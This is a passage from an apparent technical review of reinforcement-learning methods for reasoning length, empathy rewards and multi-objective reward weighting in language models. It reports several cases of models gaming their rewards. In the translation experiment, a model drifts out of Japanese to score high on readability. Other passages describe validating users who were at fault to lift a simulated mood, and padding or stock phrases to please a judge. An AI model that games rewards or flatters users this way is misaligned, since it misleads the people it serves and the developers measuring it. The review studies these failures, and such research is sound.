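| 0.7 | 35.8% | 7,557 | 84.8% | 2,343 |

When long correct answers earned no reward, they counted as wrong, and the model learned to give very short answers that were mostly wrong on both benchmarks. When long correct answers earned half the reward, the model was slightly more accurate than before training and used less than half as many tokens.

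A reward of 0.7 raised AIME24 accuracy by another 7 points and improved three of the other four benchmarks, but it also made answers about 55% longer on average. Half that reward therefore produced shorter answers but lower accuracy than the same training could have delivered. Bian and colleagues still prefer the smaller reward because it gives more accuracy per token, but someone with a difficult problem might reasonably choose the longer answers.

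Many studies of shorter reasoning compare the final model only with the one they started from, which can hide a loss of accuracy caused by the shortening. In Peng and colleagues' second model, DDCA raised average accuracy from 65.0% to 68.5%, but training with a correctness reward alone had already reached 68.1%, so most of the gain came from the extra training and not from shorter reasoning.

### Penalising parts of a trace

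A length penalty on the whole answer discourages useful and useless reasoning alike. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides each trace into steps of about 350 tokens and estimates each step's value by how much it raises the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. An answer longer than the median correct one gets a penalty proportional to the excess, so one 50% longer gets a penalty of 0.5. Most of the penalty goes to the least valuable steps.

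To check these estimates, the researchers deleted single steps and let the model continue from there. Deleting a high-value step lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, compared with 1.3 for a low-value step. They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters in several ways and averaged the results over six benchmarks:

| Reward | Length penalty | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 42.3% | 9,988 |
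| Correctness | On the whole trace | 42.6% | 5,146 |
| Correctness and step value | None | 45.7% | 6,613 |
| Correctness and step value | Spread evenly over steps | 46.3% | 5,499 |
| Correctness and step value | Mainly on low-value steps | 46.5% | 4,367 |

Aiming the penalty at low-value steps cut token use by a fifth compared with spreading it evenly, with no loss of accuracy. Rewarding valuable steps produced most of the accuracy gain, raising accuracy to 45.7% without any penalty.

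In *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) penalise individual tokens where the model is most uncertain what to write next. These are often words such as "wait" or "maybe". The penalty applies only to correct answers, and only to the part beyond the length of the shortest correct answer in the group.

Before this training, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 92.7% on MATH-500 with 3,917 tokens. The targeted penalty reduced its score to 91.7% and its token count to 2,103. Penalising the same number of random tokens instead reduced them to 88.5% and 1,734. The choice of tokens seems to matter, though the second version may have lost some accuracy because its reasoning was shorter. Across four mathematics benchmarks, the targeted penalty raised the model's average from 74.1% to 75.2%, while two methods with uniform penalties lowered it to 71.3%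 and 70.4%.

### When shortening is free

The best evidence that reasoning can be shortened with almost no loss of accuracy comes from Lorup, who used no length penalty. Qwen3.5-9B answered each training problem four times, and Lorup fine-tuned it mainly on the two shortest correct answers. After two rounds, the new model, Concise-9B, used 34% fewer tokens on 8,983 test problems and scored 82.0%, compared with 82.2% for the original. Of the reasoning tokens it saved, 86% had come after the answer was settled. *ConPress* (2026) reports a similar pattern with another method, which shortened the reasoning after the first correct answer more than the reasoning before it.

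A tight limit on reasoning length can hide some of the accuracy a model loses when its reasoning is shortened. The test had a limit of 32,000 reasoning tokens, which the original model hit 213 times on the 1,276 hardest problems and Concise-9B hit 93 times. When Lorup let the unfinished traces run on to 80,000 tokens, the original solved 32 more problems and Concise-9B solved 11 more. Concise-9B was then 25 problems behind the original (95% interval 1 to 49), and 15 of those were in competition mathematics.

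Shortening the reasoning thus barely reduces accuracy when the model usually solves the problem and merely goes on checking, or when it can't solve the problem at any length. Accuracy falls on problems at the edge of the model's ability, which may need a long search, and whenever training rewards a long correct answer little more than a wrong one. How much the answers shorten also depends on how wordy the model was to begin with. Lorup's method shortened the answers of another model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, by only 1% to 4%. All these training experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics, so the trade-off between length and accuracy may differ for larger models and other subjects.

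### The answer the user reads

A shorter trace needn't lead to a shorter answer. If a trace has 6,000 tokens and the answer has 300, halving the answer saves 150 tokens, the same as trimming 2.5% from the trace. A penalty on total length therefore creates little incentive to shorten the answer. Most of the studies above report only a single token count for the trace and answer combined.

By Lorup's figures, Concise-9B's total output was 66% as long as the original's, but its reasoning was 63% as long, so its final answers must have shrunk less than its reasoning, if they shrank at all. As a rough estimate, the answers became 7% shorter if reasoning made up 90% of the original output, or 23% longer if it made up 95%.

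Training a model to reason about its replies can make them much longer. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a method for teaching models to follow a set of principles. Its final answers were about twice as long as those from a related method, Reflect-ICL, even though training included a length penalty and the judge was told not to reward length. Some of the extra text was useful, such as when a model refused a request, explained why and offered alternatives. The paper still raises concerns about length bias, a judge's tendency to prefer longer answers regardless of content.

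DeepSeek tried to prevent this bias by matching the lengths of preferred and rejected answers. One of the models that Bhaskar and colleagues trained on preferences alone became wordier. These cases show that the risk is real, but they don't measure how large the bias is in current reward models. Even a slight bias could matter, because GRPO can magnify it just as it magnifies a tiny length penalty.

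A developer could instead penalise only the length of the final answer, which a program can measure exactly, but this could make the model colder. Suppose the model writes three correct replies to the student with the quadratic equation: a curt one of 10 tokens, a kind one of 60 and a rambling one of 1,500. With the usual penalty, their advantages are about 0.61, 0.55 and −1.15, so training discourages the rambling reply and treats the other two almost alike. Once the model stops rambling, a group may contain only the curt and kind replies. Their advantages are then about +0.71 and −0.71, so training discourages the kind reply as strongly as it would a wrong answer.

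None of these experiments measured tone, so we don't know how often a length penalty favors curt replies over kind ones in practice. Exempting roughly the first 150 tokens of the final answer from the penalty would be a simple precaution, because the curt and kind replies would then earn the same score.

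## Whether empathy can be scored well enough to train on

A program can count the words in a reply to the anxious student and check that it gives 2 and 3 as the solutions, but it can't check whether the reply made the student feel better. A reward for empathy therefore needs a judge, usually another language model, and training reinforces whatever replies the judge scores highly, even when those scores are wrong.

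### A simulated user's mood as the reward

In *RLVER* (reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards), Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had a language model play the user and track that user's mood as a score. The researchers, from the Chinese company Tencent, presented the work at the ICLR 2026 conference.

Each simulated user has a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as hearing sincere praise. After every reply from the model in training, the simulator does three things:

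1. It reasons about how the reply would affect this particular person and writes out the person's thoughts.
2. It updates an emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100.
3. It writes the person's next message to fit the new mood.

The conversation stops when the user reaches the emotional goal, after ten turns, or when the score falls to zero. The reward for the whole conversation is

reward = final emotion score / 100

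Suppose a simulated student starts at 50, drops to 35 after a curt first reply, and then climbs to 60 and 70. The reward is 0.7, which does not reflect the harm done by the first reply. MAPO, another method for training on conversations, uses turn-level rewards, which credit each reply separately. Here, the rewards could be the score changes of −15, +25 and +10. *EIBench* (2026) also assigns credit by turn. Its simulated users have a second score for trust, so it can distinguish a user who has only calmed down from one who has come to trust the model.

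### What the training changed

Wang, Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 scenarios and tested it on 100 others. They trained four versions, with and without a reasoning trace, using either GRPO or proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO is an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict the score and reinforces answers that score higher than predicted. In the table, the Sentient benchmark column shows the final emotion score in emotional conversations, and "casual chat" shows the same score in everyday ones. The last three columns are MATH-500, LiveCodeBench and IFEval.

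| Version | Sentient benchmark | Casual chat | Mathematics | Coding | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 37.8 | 77.8 | 26.7 | 70.4 |
| PPO, no trace | 61.7 | 53.4 | 76.2 | 33.3 | 72.3 |
| PPO, trace | 79.2 | 62.1 | 76.6 | 28.0 | 68.6 |
| GRPO, no trace | 68.3 | 49.2 | 77.4 | 30.0 | 72.1 |
| GRPO, trace | 72.0 | 53.0 | 75.2 | 29.3 | 69.7 |

The best version's score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model. The share of its conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The same version's mathematics score fell by 1.2 points, or 6 problems out of 500, and its coding score rose by 1.3. Across the four versions, mathematics scores fell by 0.4 to 2.6 points and coding scores rose by 1.3 to 6.6. The training included no code, so the coding gains may be partly chance.

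So a small model can learn to please a simulated user with little loss in reasoning ability. But none of these tests measures factual recall, which fell when Shi and colleagues trained the same model for empathy.

The reasoning trace raised the Sentient score by 17.5 points with PPO and by 3.7 with GRPO. A language-model judge rated the PPO version with a trace better at identifying what the user needed and recognising deep emotions, and the one without better at practical suggestions. Models without a trace also tended to settle on stock phrases such as "You're not alone". This is further evidence that writing a trace needn't make a model colder. However, some of the gap may come from differences in the prompts. Models without a trace were told to give brief, casual replies, while those with one were told to think about emotionally intelligent strategies.

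The comparison between PPO and GRPO is less clear. Among the four trained versions, PPO produced both the highest and the lowest Sentient scores. Wang, Ma and colleagues conclude that GRPO is steadier but PPO can reach a higher peak. However, when they tracked 30 test scenarios during training, GRPO with a trace reached 83.8 and PPO with a trace reached only 79.7.

The model also seems to have learned when to give advice. At the start of training, advice lowered the simulated user's emotion score by about 4 points on average. By the end, it raised the score in the PPO version with a trace, although the model still rarely gave advice. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, lists advice among RLVER's most prominent tactics, alongside validation and offers of help. The two analyses sort replies into different categories, so they may conflict less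 than they seem to.

### In what sense the reward is verifiable

A program can check the student's equation against a known solution, but there is no known solution for RLVER's emotion score. Wang, Ma and colleagues call the score verifiable because the simulator derives each change by explicit steps from the persona, the goal and the conversation so far. A person can read those steps to see why the score changed, which is impossible with an ordinary reward model that outputs only a number. But the score is still a language model's estimate of how an imaginary person would feel, and another simulator could produce a different one.

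This matters for the rise to 79.2, because DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing. The test scenarios were new, but the model had been trained on DeepSeek-V3's scores, so part of the rise may come from learning what DeepSeek-V3 in particular scores highly.

A different test showed a much smaller gain. In *PERM*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran the released RLVER model on EQ-Bench3, in which a language model grades responses to difficult social situations. The RLVER model scored 61.8 out of 100, compared with 60.1 for the original Qwen model. The original model's best score in eight runs was 61.6, so the improvement is about as large as the chance variation between runs.

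Wang, Zheng and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and EQ-Bench3 may not test the long supportive conversations that RLVER trains models on. Even so, the contrast suggests a good part of the rise was specific to the simulator.

EQ-Bench3 scores depend heavily on the judge. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* reports that RLVER scored 44.2, 44.0 and 32.0 under three judges. A developer who switched judges between two versions of a model could easily mistake the difference in scores for a change in empathy.

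### Three qualities that can't replace one another

PERM replaces the single emotion score with three, following a psychological theory in which empathy is complete only when the other person feels understood. The model first writes an analysis of the user's situation and then a reply. GPT-4o-mini scores the analysis for how well it understands the user's feelings and needs. It gives the reply two scores, one for how well the reply expresses that understanding and one for how the user would probably receive it.

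The reward combines the three scores, each between 0 and 1, as a harmonic mean:

empathy reward = 3 / (1/understanding + 1/expression + 1/reception)

Suppose one reply to the student scores 1 for understanding and 1 for expression but only 0.25 for reception, because it describes the student's shame well but leaves them just as anxious. Another reply scores 0.75 on all three. Both have an arithmetic mean of 0.75. The harmonic mean is also 0.75 for the second reply, but for the first it is 3 / (1 + 1 + 4) = 0.5. The best way to improve the first reply is to raise its weakest score, since doubling reception to 0.5 would raise the reward to 0.75.

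The same property makes the reward sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If reception deserves 0.5 and the judge gives it 0.25, the harmonic mean drops by 0.25, while an ordinary average would drop by only 0.08.

PERM also has a fourth score, from the viewpoint of a bystander who checks whether the reply is clear, accurate, concise and free of flattery. A reply loses half the difference between this score and a perfect 1, so a reply that scores 0.6 loses 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. PERM thus directly tries to reward empathy and brevity together, though it relies on the judge to notice padding and errors. Shi and colleagues followed PERM's recipe in the run that lowered factual recall, so the bystander's accuracy check evidently didn't prevent that drop.

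Training Qwen2.5-7B with PERM as the reward model raised its EQ-Bench3 score from 60.1 to 66.6, while a general-purpose reward model raised it only to 62.3. In a blinded study, more than 70% of participants preferred replies from the PERM-trained model. The study is better evidence than the benchmark because people judged the replies.

One of PERM's examples shows how much its judge has to guess. A mother at home says that her baby is asleep and the house is quiet. Wang, Zheng and colleagues say the ideal reply recognises that she is exhausted and needs encouragement. That may be true of the woman they imagined, but another mother might simply be enjoying the quiet, and she could find a model that has learned to look for hidden distress presumptuous. OpenAI has made a similar complaint about GPT-5.2 Instant.

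### A label, a format and a rubric

*Kardia-R1* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) makes part of the empathy reward checkable by a program. The model writes four passages: its understanding of the user, its reasoning, a label for the user's emotion, and the reply. One third of the reward depends on whether all four are present and in order. The model gets another third only if its emotion label matches the one in the dataset. A language model determines the last third by grading the reply on relevance, fluency, empathy, consistency with a persona, and safety.

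The emotion label can be verified, but naming an emotion correctly doesn't mean responding to it well. Matching the label may also depend on the dataset's vocabulary. GPT-4o matched it only 15% of the time, although its replies were far from the worst. Empathy is one of five criteria that make up a third of the reward, so it accounts for about a fifteenth of the total if the criteria count equally.

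Before this reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned each model on example conversations, which produced almost all of the improvement. GPT-5-mini graded the results, with empathy on a scale up to 5:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Correct emotion label | Empathy | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 2.59 | 4.49 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 66.4% | 3.74 | 4.54 |
| Fine-tuning, then a preference reward model | 44.9% | 3.10 | 4.51 |
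| Fine-tuning, then Kardia-R1's reward | 66.5% | 3.79 | 4.66 |

Across four models, Kardia-R1's reward, which uses explicit criteria, raised empathy by 0.02 to 0.08 points over fine-tuning alone. The preference reward model, which gives a single learned score, lowered empathy by about 0.6 to 0.9 points in three of the models and barely changed it in the fourth. Explicit criteria seem less harmful, even if they add little.

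Three psychology experts also compared replies in 160 cases and preferred Kardia-R1's to GPT-4o's, particularly for empathy and relevance. The comparison doesn't show how much of this was due to the reward and how much to the fine-tuning.

### How often judges agree with people

All these methods assume that a language model can recognise the more empathetic of two replies. Shi and colleagues tested this on everyday worries and emotionally worded factual questions. GPT-4o wrote an empathetic and a colder reply to each, similar in length and practical content, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a short neutral one. Three to five people rated each reply from 1 to 5, and no one saw more than one reply to the same question. The researchers ranked the replies by median rating and checked how often various evaluators gave the same ranking.

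Two of the evaluators were large language models. Shi and colleagues trained others, using a much smaller model and about 45,000 texts rated for empathy. They also included an older automatic warmth score.

| Evaluator | Empathetic or colder reply, similar length | Empathetic or short neutral reply | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 59.7% | 99.7% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 57.2% | 98.7% | 0.78 |
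| Best trained evaluator | 58.3% | 97.7% | 0.78 |
| Older warmth score | 50.7% | 11.7% | 0.31 |

The overall agreement of 0.80 is less impressive than it sounds because it averages an easy comparison and a hard one. A judge that always chose the longer reply would get nearly all of the easy pairs right and perhaps half of the hard ones, for an overall score of around 0.75. High agreement on the easy pairs therefore doesn't establish that the evaluators are responding to empathy, though they may well be.

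The hard comparison is closer to training, because the answers in a GRPO group are often similar in length and content. On everyday worries, where empathy matters most, Gemini's judgments matched people's on 54.5% of the hard pairs and GPT-4o's on 50.3%. On the factual questions, both matched about 70% of the time.

The scoring behind these percentages was slightly harsh, because Shi and colleagues counted near-ties as disagreements. Even an excellent judge might have been marked wrong when people rated two replies almost equally. But an automatic check had already removed pairs in which the supposedly empathetic reply didn't show more empathy, which may have made the task easier.

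GPT-4o did better at rating answers to mental-health questions on CounselBench. Its agreement with human ratings was 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shi and colleagues chose the best of five judge prompts by this same measure, so the figure may be a little high. The answers may also have varied more in quality than the matched pairs did, which would make them easier to rate.

### When people disagree

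A judge can't closely match human raters who disagree with each other. Shi and colleagues found that their raters differed greatly in how generous they were and how much of the scale they used. But the raters usually ranked the replies to a question in the same order, and GRPO depends mostly on that order. If one rater gives two replies 2 and 3 and another gives them 4 and 5, the advantages are the same because GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

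The raters were also reading replies to someone else's problem. The weak correlation between the judges and the participants in Huang and colleagues' study suggests that people who had the conversation may judge it differently. A reward based on outside raters' scores would therefore train a model to seem empathetic to people who weren't in the conversation.

A judge's mistakes do less harm if they are random. When a judge agrees with people 60% of the time, six comparisons in ten push the model toward what people prefer and four push it away. Random mistakes cancel part of the progress, but the model still improves over thousands of comparisons, only more slowly. If the mistakes share a cause, such as a bias toward long replies, the model learns to write long replies.

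Today's judges therefore seem good enough to train a model to give obviously kinder answers instead of terse ones. They are much less reliable at choosing between two decent replies, which training requires them to do soon after the model's answers stop being cold.

### Ways to score well without more empathy

The older warmth score shows how badly length bias can distort scores. It gave "Just OK." 0.187, but gave only 0.091 to a sympathetic two-sentence reply that offered to listen. A model trained to maximise this score might learn to give short, dismissive replies.

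Language-model judges more often have the opposite bias. Shi and colleagues suspect that verbosity, fluency and politeness can affect the scores GPT-4o and Gemini give when two replies differ only slightly in empathy. GRPO would then magnify the small differences in score, as it does with a small length penalty. In their own training run, Shi and colleagues added a penalty of 0.001 for each token beyond 768. A program can apply this penalty exactly, but most supportive replies need far fewer than 768 tokens, so a model could still pad a two-line answer into several paragraphs without penalty.

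Wang, Ma and colleagues argue that longer output doesn't explain RLVER's scores. The model trained with PPO and a reasoning trace at first wrote less than the version without a trace, and its output grew only after its emotion scores had risen. Length is therefore unlikely to have caused the early gains, though the later growth is a reason to keep monitoring length.

Questions can also make a conversation longer. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests how models complete tasks for emotional users, found that empathetic replies came with more follow-up questions in every group of models. Some of these questions help, but others add a turn without resolving anything. A reward based only on the user's final mood does not directly penalize the unhelpful ones.

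A model can also improve someone's mood by agreeing with them, which is a more serious problem. In 66 of RLVER's 500 training scenarios, or 13%, the user wanted to hear that they were not at fault. If such users had the same effect here as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the model would side with people who were at fault about 4 percentage points more often. Other RLVER users hoped for help with self-reflection, which could offset some of this effect.

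*Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) rewards a model for the user's cognitive growth as well as emotional relief. It reports better results than training on a single measure of the user's state. In principle, this approach rewards the model for helping someone see a conflict differently, even when agreeing with them would be more soothing.

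### Users who are hard to help

*Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested RLVER on simulated users who manipulated the model, became more hostile or demanded unconditional validation. The test covered 480 conversations across eight combinations of model and prompting, with scores designed to penalise formulaic replies.

The PPO version of RLVER with a trace scored 0.963, compared with 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size, and none of its conversations collapsed. It also detected users' hidden intentions 47% more often. But it did not differ significantly from the untrained model on a separate measure of how well a model tracks the user's emotional state (p = 0.650).

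This pattern could arise because the reward depends on how the user ends up feeling, not on whether the model can identify the user's emotions. Someone who responds to every upset person with the same patient sympathy will calm many of them without knowing who is angry and who is ashamed, but this won't work for people who need something else.

Tracking may have improved despite this result. The test had only about 60 conversations per combination, so it could have missed a modest gain, and a model may respond to a change of mood without mentioning it in its text. S K and colleagues limit their conclusion to observable behaviour with this family of simulators, and say that it isn't evidence of readiness for clinical use.

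*Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (2026) describes a conversation with a user who was angry about a conflict over their creative work. RLVER endorsed the user's hostile view of the other person, the conflict got worse, and the emotion score fell to 10. The untrained model kept repeating general relationship advice and ended at 45. A model trained with the paper's own method recognised that the user wanted credit for their effort and ended at 98. This is a single conversation, chosen to present the paper's method at its best, but it shows that validation can fail even when judged by the user's mood.

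Most simulated users are easier than this. *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026) warns that they tend to explain themselves clearly and accept support within a few turns, which makes models look better than they are. Wang, Ma and colleagues used PPO to train a model on harder users. These users accepted the model's approach 33% of the time instead of 52% and revealed less about their feelings.

The models learned less from the harder users. With a trace, the Sentient score was 66.4 after training on the harder users and 79.2 after training on the easier ones. Without a trace, the scores were 19.8 and 61.7. Even when tested with the harder users, the model with a trace scored 44.7 after training on them and 59.6 after training on the easier ones. The researchers suspect that users who rarely respond well give a weak model too little to learn from. Starting with cooperative users and adding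 difficult ones later might work better, but the researchers didn't test this.

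## Whether a weighted sum of rewards gives the balance its weights describe

Even with a perfect judge of empathy, a developer would still have to combine its scores with those for correctness and length. Most developers use a weighted sum. Giving correctness twice the weight of warmth often doesn't make it matter twice as much in training, because GRPO and its successors rescale the scores before the model learns from them.

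### Four answers and three goals

Suppose the model gives the student with the quadratic equation four answers, and each scores 1 or 0 for being correct, warm and brief:

| Answer | Correct | Warm | Brief | Sum | Advantage | Sum, correctness doubled | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | +0.58 | 3 | +1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | +0.58 | 3 | +1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.58 | 2 | −1 |
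| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.73 | 2 | −1 |

These advantages use the population standard deviation, which divides by 4 instead of 3.

Answer C is kind and brief, but it wrongly confirms −2 and −3. With equal weights, GRPO reinforces C as strongly as A and B, and discourages only D, which is correct but cold and long. Doubling the weight on correctness puts C below A and B but still level with D.

The weights themselves cause these ties. Equal weights make warmth and brevity together worth twice as much as correctness, so C is supposed to beat D. If correctness has a weight of 3, the sums are 4, 4, 2 and 3. Every correct answer then beats C, as it would with any weight above 2. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves more generally that GRPO can't distinguish between answers in a group that have the same weighted sum, however different their separate scores are.

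GRPO loses more information when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has two answers, and each is scored on two goals. If one answer meets neither goal and the other meets one, their summed rewards are 0 and 1, and their advantages are about −0.71 and +0.71 with the sample standard deviation. If the better answer meets both goals, the sums are 0 and 2, but the advantages are the same. Liu and colleagues call it reward collapse when different results produce the same training signal.

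Leaving out the division would give ±0.5 in the first case and ±1 in the second. Liu and colleagues tried this on tool calling, where a model must call software functions with the right names and values. Without the division, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached about the same accuracy as with ordinary GRPO (29.3% compared with 30.2%), but it never learned the required output format, which the GRPO-trained model used 76% of the time.

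### Normalising each goal separately

Their own remedy is GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation), which the chip company NVIDIA published in January 2026. It normalises each goal's scores within the group before adding them:

goal's advantage = (score − group mean for that goal) / group standard deviation for that goal

combined advantage = weight₁ × first goal's advantage + weight₂ × second goal's advantage + …

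final advantage = (combined advantage − batch mean) / batch standard deviation

The batch contains all the answers to all the prompts in one training step. The last line stops the advantages from growing as a developer adds goals. Without it, some of NVIDIA's runs failed to converge.

For the four answers to the student, the first two lines give:

| Answer | Correctness | Warmth | Brevity | Combined | Combined, correctness doubled |
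|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.58 | −1 | +1 | +0.58 | +1.15 |
| B | +0.58 | +1 | −1 | +0.58 | +1.15 |
| C | −1.73 | +1 | +1 | +0.27 | −1.46 |
| D | +0.58 | −1 | −1 | −1.42 | −0.85 |

With equal weights, GDPO still reinforces C, the wrong answer, but less than it reinforces A and B. Doubling the weight on correctness puts C last, as a developer would probably want.

GDPO does better here because wrong answers are rarer in this group than cold or long ones. GDPO divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.43 for correctness and 0.5 for the other two goals, so correctness counts 1.15 times as much as the developer specified. Doubling the weight on correctness gives it an effective weight of 2.31, just above the 2 needed to put D ahead of C. GRPO with a weight of 2.31 would rank the four answers the same way. Within one group, GDPO is therefore still a weighted sum, but its weights depend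 on how much the answers differ on each goal. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) derives this result in general.

The same adjustment can favour a wrong answer. Suppose a cold reasoning model gives 16 answers. Eight are correct, and the only warm one is wrong. With equal weights, GDPO gives the warm answer −1 for correctness and +3.87 for warmth, a total of 2.87. A correct, cold answer gets 1 − 0.26 = 0.74. If the developer doubles the weight on correctness, the wrong answer still scores higher, 1.87 to 1.74. Under plain GRPO with the same doubled weight, the correct answers would score higher, with a total reward of 2 each against 1 for the warm answer.

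GDPO thus amplifies whichever goal the model rarely meets or rarely misses. A cold model rarely gives warm answers, so GDPO might teach it warmth quickly, though it could also reinforce some warm but incorrect answers.

Normalising each reward separately doesn't remove every tie either. If two answers are correct and cold and a third is warm and wrong, each answer's rewards sum to 1, so GRPO provides no training signal. Liu and colleagues cite this pattern of scores as one where GDPO can provide a signal, but with equal weights the advantages for the two goals are exact opposites, so they cancel when added.

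### Accuracy and length in NVIDIA's tests

Liu and colleagues trained three models on 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with 16 answers to each problem. An answer earned 1 for being correct and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME, the hardest of their five benchmarks, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
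|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

Training with GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than training with GRPO in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. GDPO was more accurate in ten, GRPO in four, and they tied in one. GRPO's training also became unstable in the smallest model. After about 400 steps, its correctness score began to fall and its longest answers got longer again, while GDPO kept improving on both.

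GDPO reduced the accuracy lost to the length limit on hard problems but didn't eliminate the loss. All three models were still less accurate on AIME than before training, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct lost almost 7 points.

In the coding experiment, the goals were passing tests, staying within the length limit and, in some runs, avoiding crashes. The length reward counted only when the code passed every test. These are averages over the four benchmarks, all for DeepSeek-R1-7B:

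| Training | Tests passed | Over the limit | Code with bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 79.4% | 34.8% |
| GRPO, two goals | 60.9% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
| GDPO, two goals | 63.4% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| GRPO, three goals | 61.9% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| GDPO, three goals | 62.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

With two goals, GDPO passed more tests than GRPO, with answers of about the same length. With three, the two methods passed the same number of tests, but GDPO produced fewer overlong answers and slightly fewer bugs. Adding the third goal made GRPO's answers exceed the length limit more often and lowered GDPO's test score by 1.4 points.

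### An easy goal can dominate whatever its weight

In the mathematics runs, the models learned to stay within the length limit in about 100 steps, and their correctness dropped while they did so. Liu and colleagues tried to prevent this by lowering the weight on length while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the AIME results were:

| Weight on length | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over the limit | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over the limit |
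|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Before training, 85.6% of answers exceeded the limit. After training, fewer than 5% did, even with the weight cut to a quarter. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model tends to maximise an easy reward unless its weight is very small. Under GRPO, however, the lowest weight recovered about 3 of the 5 points of accuracy that the model had lost.

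The weight matters so little partly because it cancels out of GRPO's advantages when only the length reward differs between answers, just as the size of a small length penalty does. This can happen when all 16 answers to a hard problem are wrong. GDPO keeps the weight in such a group, but the model can still earn the length reward on every problem by writing less, while it can earn the correctness reward only on problems it is able to solve.

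Warmth could be an easy goal too. If a judge rewards any answer that opens with "You've got this!", the model can earn that reward on every prompt, and halving the weight on warmth might hardly reduce the number of stock phrases. The weights on length had a steadier effect once Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers.

### Scores that vary more count for more

Four months before GDPO, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, had identified a different fault in GRPO. When it adds raw scores, the reward that varies most controls the result. For unrelated rewards and a very large group, they prove that

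correlation of a reward with the advantage = that reward's standard deviation / standard deviation of the sum

Suppose a judge scores warmth from 1 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2, while correctness is 0 or 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two scores are uncorrelated, their sum has a standard deviation of √(4 + 0.25), or about 2.06. The advantage computed from that sum has a correlation of 0.97 with warmth and only 0.24 with correctness, even though the developer gave both a weight of 1.

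MO-GRPO normalises each reward within the group and adds the results. This is GDPO's formula without the batch step, so it gives the same numbers for the four answers to the student. If two rewards are unrelated, each has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage.

The clearest demonstration is a translation experiment in which Ichihara and colleagues rewarded small models for accurate translations and for easy Japanese. The readability score varied more than the accuracy score, and the Llama model trained with GRPO learned to raise it by avoiding difficult Japanese words, until it stopped writing Japanese at all. One of its outputs was a simple English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini picked the GRPO model's output over the original model's only 36% of the time, compared with 69% for the MO-GRPO model's output.

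The same thing happened in Chinese, where the share of Llama's output that wasn't Chinese rose from 15% to 69% under GRPO and fell to 6% under MO-GRPO. But fixing the faulty reward helped about as much as changing the algorithm. With a large penalty for writing in the wrong language, GRPO's non-Chinese share fell to 1% and its win rate was 71.5%, almost as high as MO-GRPO's 74.0%.

Ichihara and colleagues also tried measuring each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older data, and using those figures throughout training. This worked nearly as well as MO-GRPO. It would also avoid the shifting weights described above, since a point of warmth would count the same in every group. But the figures can be wrong for new kinds of prompt, which can make training unstable.

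Another of their experiments, more relevant to tone, combined a preference reward model of a type that tends to score long answers higher with a reward for staying close to the length of a reference answer. GRPO raised Qwen's preference score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. With MO-GRPO, the scores were 5.51 and 0.44. The researchers consider MO-GRPO's result the right one when two goals conflict, but a developer who ran the training to get better answers would have gained almost nothing.

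MO-GRPO gives all goals equal weight. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that this is unsuitable when one goal matters more than another, as with safety and style, and they leave other weightings to future work.

### Keeping the weights and changing the size of the update

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, object to a narrower part of GRPO. The number it divides by depends on how much each reward varies and on how the rewards vary together, and a reward with a large scale dominates both. In one of their examples, a single reward out of three accounts for 91% of the total variance. CorrGRPO, published in September 2026, keeps the ordinary weighted sum but divides by a number from which scale has been removed:

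advantage = (sum − group mean) / √(sum of all correlations between the rewards)

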